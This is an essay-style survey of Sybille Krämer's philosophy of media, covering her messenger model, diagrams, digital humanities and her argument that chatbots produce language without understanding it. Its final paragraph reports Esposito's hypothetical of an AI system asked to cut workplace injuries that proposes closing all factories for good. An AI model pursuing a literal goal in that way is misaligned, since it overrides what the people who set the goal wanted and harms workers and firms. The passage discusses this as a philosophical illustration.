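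Krämer ends with maps, where the objection that media shape what they carry is strongest. She explains in *›Kartographischer Impuls‹ und ›operative Bildlichkeit‹* that no flat map can show the areas, angles, outlines, distances and directions of the curved earth without distortion. Mercator's projection, for example, preserves angles but makes Greenland look about as big as Africa. Some theorists therefore regard maps as constructions, while ordinary users treat them as windows on the world. Krämer thinks both have a point, because distortion makes maps possible, but people have to overlook it while finding their way.

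### Can a messenger be creative?

Two years later Krämer returned to the objection in *Übertragen als Transfiguration* (Krämer 2010). She concedes that the power of media to shape things may be the weak spot of her model, and adds that the model qualifies her 2003 paper, which stressed what media constitute. She answers that transmission can itself create something when it turns a thing into its complementary opposite, which she calls "transfiguration". Even drawing a line is an example. The hand moves for a second or two and leaves a figure that the eye takes in all at once, so a stretch of time becomes an arrangement in space.

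Her main example comes from Descartes. Greek geometers understood the product of two lengths as an area and the product of three as a solid, so a product of four had no obvious meaning. Descartes found a way to multiply lengths that gives another length. Suppose two lines start at a point B. On the first, A is at a distance of 1 from B and D is at a distance of 3. On the second, C is at a distance of 2. The line through D parallel to AC cuts the second line at a point E. Triangles BAC and BDE have the same proportions, so BE is 6 units long, the product of 3 and 2.

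With this method, x⁴ can be a line just as x can, so every operation in an equation has a counterpart in a drawing. In Krämer's view, translating figures into equations in this way produced an idea missing since antiquity, that of quantity in general, whether counted or measured. She thinks modern science would be inconceivable without this idea.

The example is persuasive, but it fits poorly with the idea of a medium as a messenger, because a messenger isn't supposed to add a new concept of quantity to what it carries. Krämer also says that the axes of a coordinate system are the condition for the figures that people draw in it, which is close to what her opponents say about media in general. Her view still differs from theirs in one way, since the axes are ink on paper that somebody had to draw, not a foundation that lies behind all experience. She can therefore ask in each case what a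 medium adds, whereas someone who accepts Kittler's dictum has already decided the answer. The messenger remains a good description of how media appear to people while they work smoothly, but it is less good as an account of everything media do.

The essay also places her closer to Weimar than the talk of two schools suggests. It appeared in a journal that Siegert co-edited, and she names his work on the postal system as one of the forerunners of her model. Her account of the line also resembles his account of the door, since the line separates left from right and belongs to neither side.

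### Writing and diagrams

Krämer had meanwhile been working on the visual side of writing. Her first project in "Bild, Schrift, Zahl" dealt with notational iconicity. In the project description, *Notational Iconicity*, she sets out to free the theory of writing from the debate about speech and literacy. She compares the visible surface of a text to a score that the reader performs, and asks what happens to this surface in electronic hypertext.

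The graduate school took up the subject on a larger scale, with applicants from thirteen disciplines, including Egyptology, Japanese studies, psychology and computer science. Its hypothesis, according to the DFG's *GRK 1458*, was that all writing, alphabetic or not, is a hybrid of language and image. One example is the crossword puzzle, where a single letter can belong to two words at once, which is impossible in speech. Solving a crossword also requires knowing a language, which fits the idea of a hybrid. Musical scores, corrections in a manuscript and anagrams also depend on where the marks stand. *Schriftbildlichkeit* (2012), a large volume edited by Krämer, Cancik-Kirschbaum and Totzke, opened a book series on the subject.

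If writing is partly image, it has much in common with tables, graphs and maps. In an essay in Heßler and Mersch's *Logik des Bildlichen* (2009), Krämer asked whether "grammatology", Jacques Derrida's name for the study of writing, should give way to a "diagrammatology", a study of how marks arranged on a flat surface help people to think. She developed this idea in *Figuration, Anschauung, Erkenntnis* ("Figuration, Intuition, Knowledge", 2016), where she traces diagrammatic thinking through the theories of knowledge of Plato, Descartes, Kant and Wittgenstein, and explains the use of inscribed surfaces by what she calls a cultural technique of flattening.

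One of the diagrams she discusses is Kant's example of a triangle. A geometer can find out what its three angles add up to by drawing, but not by thinking about the definition, a figure enclosed by three straight lines. The geometer draws a triangle with corners A, B and C, extends the side BC beyond C, and draws a line from C parallel to the side BA. There are now three angles side by side at C. One is the triangle's own angle, and the other two equal the angles at A and B. Together they make a straight line, so the angles of the triangle add up to 180 degrees.

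The geometer found this out by adding two lines and looking at the result. She drew one particular triangle, but her conclusion holds for all triangles. According to Kant, this is because she attends only to how she constructed the figure, and the construction doesn't depend on the lengths of the sides or the sizes of the angles. A diagram is thus a visible object that people can use to reason about something general, as long as they know which of its features to ignore. A well-known false proof that all triangles have two equal sides convinces people because the drawing puts one point on the wrong side of a line.

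Krämer's larger claim is that people use diagrams to find their way in a subject much as they use maps to find their way in a country. Schörkhuber (2017) opened a review of the book with a similar point, calling such orientation a cultural technique that can also help with "intellectual movements" in confusing fields of knowledge. *Thinking with Diagrams* (2016), which Krämer edited with the semiotician Christina Ljungberg, extends the subject to art history, logic and the sciences. According to its publisher, diagrams also intervene in what they represent, a role Krämer did not give the messenger in 2008.

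## What has she argued about digital culture and artificial intelligence?

Krämer argues that the digital is much older than the computer, and that chatbots produce language without understanding it. In 1994 she edited *Geist, Gehirn, künstliche Intelligenz* ("Mind, Brain, Artificial Intelligence"), a volume on contemporary models of thinking. In 2015 she edited a volume on the English mathematician Ada Lovelace and the women who followed her in computing. Berlin's international literature festival highlighted both volumes, along with her book on the medium as messenger, when she appeared there in 2019.

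In 1843 Lovelace published a program for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many fields of mathematics, on a machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. Krämer calls Lovelace's program the first executable one, though some historians dispute this because Babbage had drafted others earlier. In *Digitalism as a cultural technique*, an essay for the Goethe-Institut, Krämer points out that Lovelace laid the program out as a table for human eyes, although the machine would have needed only holes in punched cards. Lovelace also saw that such a machine could work on signs for words or musical notes.

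### From a lecture in Cologne to a journal

In February 2018, two months before her Berlin chair ended, Krämer opened the annual conference of German-speaking digital humanists in Cologne. Her lecture, *Der Stachel des Digitalen*, consisted of nine theses and later gave her book its title. She observed that most humanities scholars distrust the digital humanities because they fear that statistics will displace interpretation. In reply, she distinguished the digital humanities from "digital literacy", her term for the cultural technique of writing on screens and searching online catalogues, which nearly all scholars now practise. The digital humanities are a narrower set of research methods in which scholars encode their material so that a machine can read it, run an algorithm on it, turn the results into diagrams that people can read, and ideally learn something they could hardly have found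 out otherwise.

Krämer suspects that these methods work best on questions that resemble detective work. For example, authors differ in how often they use particular words, mostly without noticing. If the frequencies in an anonymous text match those in one author's known works, that author probably wrote it.

Krämer also ran a series of DFG-funded symposia on the digital in the humanities with the literary scholar Martin Huber and the media historian Claus Pias. One result was a volume by Huber, Krämer and Pias (2020), *Wovon sprechen wir, wenn wir von Digitalisierung sprechen?* ("What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Digitization?"). In the introduction, Krämer and Pias complain that "digitization" once referred to a technique in telecommunications but now refers to an epochal change in every area of life. The word no longer distinguishes anything if nothing is non-digital any more.

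Krämer edits the journal *Philosophy & Digitality* with the philosophers Gabriele Gramelsberger and Jörg Noller. The journal grew out of an online working group on the philosophy of digitality that later became part of the German Society for Philosophy. She also seems to be an adviser to the project "How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?" According to the Volkswagen Foundation, which funds the project, the media scholar Jens Schröter leads it with three colleagues from Vienna, Bonn and Karlsruhe. Krämer was one of two outside experts who discussed the project's methods at a workshop in August 2021.

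### Digital before the computer

The 2025 book *Der Stachel des Digitalen* expands the nine theses to twelve. Krämer says in the preface that she does not practise the digital humanities herself and isn't asking anyone else to. She wants other scholars to accept the digital humanities as a legitimate extension of their methods, and to correct their picture of their own work in the process. This correction is the "sting" of the title, which the publisher Suhrkamp translates as "barb".

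For Krämer, digitizing means breaking something continuous into separate units, which people can then combine and recombine by rules. Speech is a continuous stream of sound, and the alphabet divides it into a few dozen letters. The letters of "stop" also make "spot", "post" and "tops". She calls the alphabet a prototype of a digital system in *Cultural history of digitisation*, a lecture for HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute.

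Lists and indexes take this further. In the index of a history book, "baptism" may stand next to "barley" only because both words begin with "ba". Someone who understood neither word could sort them correctly, and a reader can use the index to find every passage on barley without reading the book. Krämer regards telephone directories and card catalogues as databases from before the computer. They don't tell a story with a beginning and an end, and scholars have always depended on them.

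The definition is broad, and would also cover Morse code and strings of coloured beads. This does little harm as long as "early form" isn't taken to mean "the same thing". A card catalogue, for example, needs a person to search it. In the 2020 volume, the media theorist Florian Sprenger argues that computers now process so much data so quickly that the difference in quantity has become a difference in kind, because no amount of human labour could replace them. Krämer shows convincingly that the signs have a long history, but the speed and scale of processing are new.

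### The advantages of flatness

People live in three dimensions but surround themselves with flat surfaces, from tattoos and cave paintings to maps and telephones. Krämer calls the practice of putting things on such surfaces the cultural technique of flattening. A flat surface has no behind or underneath, so everything on it is open to view. On a timeline, for example, anyone can see at once that the lives of Descartes (1596 to 1650) and Leibniz (1646 to 1716) overlapped by four years, although nobody could have observed both lives from beginning to end.

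In *Wider die Tiefenrhetorik* ("Against the Rhetoric of Depth", 2020), a paper for a talk in Leipzig, Krämer contrasts flattening with the way humanities scholars talk about texts. They like to say that a text's meaning lies hidden beneath its surface and that interpretation has to dig it out. Krämer thinks they overlook how much of their work is on the surface. Before anyone can interpret a manuscript, somebody has to find, date, edit and catalogue it. Universities often class such work as auxiliary and give it little prestige. Much of it involves counting, so scholars who count with computers are continuing an old practice.

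Krämer still sees a role for interpretation. An airport display board shows only letters and figures, which become information when passengers take them to be about real aircraft. In her terms, interpretation restores the depth that the surface removes.

Krämer shows that counting belongs to the humanities, but not whether it will answer a particular scholarly question. She leaves that to the individual disciplines, which she numbers at about forty-five. Her view is sensible, and rather less provocative than her title suggests.

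### Are the digital humanities more than statistics?

In a 2025 review of *Der Stachel des Digitalen*, Christopher Nunn, who works on digital methods in theology, recommends the book but objects that Krämer defines the digital humanities too narrowly. For most of the book she treats them as statistical work on large collections of data. But many digital humanists annotate texts with layers of information, or publish digital editions that show how versions of a work differ. Others use computers to read a single novel more closely. Nunn denies that such work is based on flattening.

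Krämer partly answers this in her tenth thesis, where she discusses two projects in detail. In the first, the literary scholar Andrew Piper used word statistics to compare the parts of Augustine's *Confessions* before and after his conversion, and found that their vocabulary differs markedly. He then looked for the same two-part pattern in 450 novels and 150 autobiographies, and found it in literary texts but not in philosophical ones. The second project concerns the papyrus scrolls of Herculaneum, which the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal. Scholars have tried to open or read them since the eighteenth century, most recently with machine learning, which helps recover single letters.

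The scrolls show that Krämer's digital humanities need not involve a large collection of texts, and Nunn agrees that this widens her definition considerably. But the machine's role is still to find patterns, so the definition excludes editions and annotation. A better answer is in her seventh thesis, on the Jesuit Roberto Busa, who began an index to the works of Thomas Aquinas in 1949. Busa had to record explicitly many things that a human reader supplies without thinking, and Krämer considers this annotation his real innovation. She could have used the case to widen her definition, but in 2018 she had rejected the idea of the digital humanities as a "big tent", so the narrowness is at least partly a choice.

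### How a chatbot writes without understanding

In the preface, dated January 2025, Krämer remarks that the development of chatbots overtook her while she was writing. She discusses them in the eleventh thesis. She had already lectured on them in Cologne in January 2024, under the title *Die Nicht-Vernunft der Chatbots* ("The Non-Reason of Chatbots"), and she sets out her argument in English in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* (2025).

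She starts from the fact that chatbots process written language. The large language models behind them are AI systems trained on very large bodies of text to predict and produce more. Software first cuts the text into tokens, short strings of characters that often include a blank space. These spaces are a feature of writing, since speakers don't pause between all their words. Written language also has statistical regularities that writers produce without knowing it. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov calculated some of them for Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. A program can likewise tell Italian from German by the frequency of letter combinations, without understanding either language.

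The next step is to turn meaning into distance. Krämer's example is the German word "Bank", which can mean a financial institution or a bench. In a much simplified version with two coordinates, a program has placed "credit" at (9, 1), "pond" at (1, 9) and "Bank" halfway between them at (5, 5). If "credit" occurs in the same sentence, the program moves "Bank" halfway towards it, to (7, 3). "Bank" is now about 2.8 units from "credit" and 8.5 from "pond", so the program will continue the sentence with words about money, which requires no knowledge of what money is. A real model learns from its training text where to place the tokens and how strongly each should affect the others. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token, adds one of the likely ones to the text and starts again.

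Krämer says that such spaces have as many axes as the model has parameters, which would mean billions. This is a mistake, though it doesn't affect her argument. Parameters are the numbers a model calculates with, and the space in which it positions tokens has far fewer axes. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters but only 12,288 axes in its token space.

This method can bring out knowledge that no single text contains. Krämer's example is the distance from Palermo to Berlin. A model can estimate it from information about other places in Europe found across many texts, even if no training text includes the distance itself. She therefore describes chatbots' output as original and rejects the idea that they merely copy.

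Finally, she compares the language model with Leibniz's calculus, in which people set meaning aside while they calculate. According to Nunn's account of the eleventh thesis, people return to meaning afterwards, but a language model never does. Krämer also insists on looking at the user and the machine together, which makes the difference smaller. The user asks a meaningful question, the model processes tokens, and the user restores meaning by interpreting the result.

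Krämer herself points out that the comparison is limited, because a formal language builds complex expressions from simple ones by fixed rules and language models don't. Leibniz is a good precedent for handling signs without regard to meaning, but his work doesn't explain how a model arrives at a suitable sentence. Her emphasis on writing is also open to question, since some newer systems cut recorded speech into tokens and continue it without a transcript. Breaking language into units seems essential, but the alphabet is only one way to do it.

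### Communication or mediation?

Krämer also asks whether people communicate with chatbots. Nunn reports that she considers three theories. The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treat speaking as a form of action, and Krämer holds that a chatbot has neither the intentions nor the agency for this. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann requires less, but he still considers understanding necessary for communication. The sociologist Elena Esposito speaks of "artificial communication", but Krämer replies that an exchange cut off from all understanding shouldn't be called communication. She calls it "technical mediation" instead. The chatbot stands between an individual user and the collective memory stored in its data, and people remain responsible for judging whether its answers are true.

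Esposito agrees that the machine understands nothing. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito (2025) argues that communication in Luhmann's theory doesn't require the partners to share a thought. An article succeeds if readers use it to form their own thoughts, which will differ from the author's. An algorithm can therefore take part in communication if its users can do the same with its output. In *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026), she says she thinks "mediation" is the wrong word for what a chatbot does. A search engine mediates because it leads the user to pages that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes an answer to a particular question, often an answer that nobody has formulated before.

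Both have a point about Luhmann. The user understands the chatbot's answer, so this half of the exchange can count as communication by his standard, but nobody understands the user's question. Krämer's term also has a difficulty, since a mediator normally passes on something from somebody, and it is hard to say who sent an answer that no one wrote. She doesn't always keep to the term. c:o/re announced her July 2026 lecture in Aachen with the subtitle "Do Chatbots Understand What They Communicate — Almost Perfectly?"

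### Would better models change her mind?

Some researchers think the models do understand something. In their *Introduction* to the July 2025 issue of *Philosophy & Digitality*, Durt and Krämer summarize a study by Hadi Asghari and Filip Biały, who tested how well seven language models could recall theories of justice, apply them to new cases and reflect on them. One model showed sophisticated comprehension, while others gave confused or generic answers. Asghari and Biały suggest that models may contain something like a map of concepts, but they still regard its workings as fundamentally different from human understanding. Durt and Krämer also cite Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who consider the possibility that machines have new modes of understanding.

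Models have improved much since Krämer finished her book. They now interpret images, operate other software, complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove. Some of her claims depend on what models can do. She writes that language models have no reference to the world "at least at the current stage", and describes them as living in a purely textual universe. That description no longer fits a system that runs a program, detects the error when it fails, and fixes it.

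Machines can only partly judge truth. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a second program can check each step without understanding it. This checking reduces truth to correctness, as Leibniz wanted. People still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant to prove.

Her central claim doesn't depend on what a chatbot can do, however. In *Does Writing have a Future?* (2025), the philosopher David Gunkel attributes the demand for access to things to an old prejudice about language. Krämer replies that people are living bodies among other bodies, and so never live in texts alone. If understanding requires such a life, no test result could show that a chatbot understands. Her claim is then about what understanding is, and someone who defines it by what a system can do will disagree.

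Krämer also supports her claim by describing how the machine works, which is less convincing. She says that calculable distances have replaced meaning. But a physiologist could describe a human brain purely in terms of cells and electrical signals, and nobody would conclude that its owner understands nothing. Her own comparison with the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit suggests that the same text can be described accurately both in statistical terms and in terms of meaning. She would need a further argument to show that only the statistical description can be true of the machine. At the end of the essay she allows that language models belong to a development of "non-human forms of meaning, understanding, cognition, and intelligence", which brings her quite close to Mitchell and Krakauer.

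### Opaque systems and a "digital Enlightenment"

Krämer is more worried about what people fail to understand. Written algebra turned a secret art into one that schools could teach, because anyone could check the rules. Machine learning reverses this. A trained program may recognize cats very reliably, but nobody can tell from examining it how it does so. In her Goethe-Institut essay, Krämer writes that the efficiency of such technologies "swallows up the transparency". She adds that people use all technology without fully knowing how it works, so the tension between efficiency and transparency can be eased but never removed.

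In 2018 she described the screen as having two sides. Users in front of it can find and produce knowledge more freely than ever, while algorithms and devices behind it exchange data in ways that users can hardly control. She warned that networks can turn into traps, and mentioned the monopolies of large internet companies and the misuse of data. She called for a "digital Enlightenment" in response, but left it to the humanities to work out what that would mean. She returned to the theme in talks at IFK in Vienna and HKW in Berlin.

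The last thesis of her book is a little more concrete, using the debate on open access, the free publication of research online, to show how far digital promises and reality can diverge. She thinks digital means can solve many of the problems, but only within suitable legal, economic and political arrangements. According to Nunn, she ends with an appeal for "epistemic patience" and "cultural confidence". This appeal is thin as a programme because it doesn't specify who should open up which systems, or to whom.

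In her 2025 essay, Krämer says that people who imagine AI as human-like often come to see it as a rival that will take away human control. When the Goethe-Institut asked for her worst AI nightmare, she answered that we should fear human stupidity and unreason, not machine intelligence. She does not discuss AI regulation or the technical field of AI safety in the 2025 essay or in her essay for the Goethe-Institut, and the announcement of her 2026 lecture does not mention them.

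This answers people who expect machines to develop human ambitions, but one can worry about AI without expecting that. Esposito, who also denies that machines think, describes a system that is asked to reduce workplace injuries drastically and proposes closing all the factories for good. The system has no wish for power and has followed its instructions. It is dangerous because, as Krämer emphasizes, it processes words without grasping what the people who wrote them wanted.
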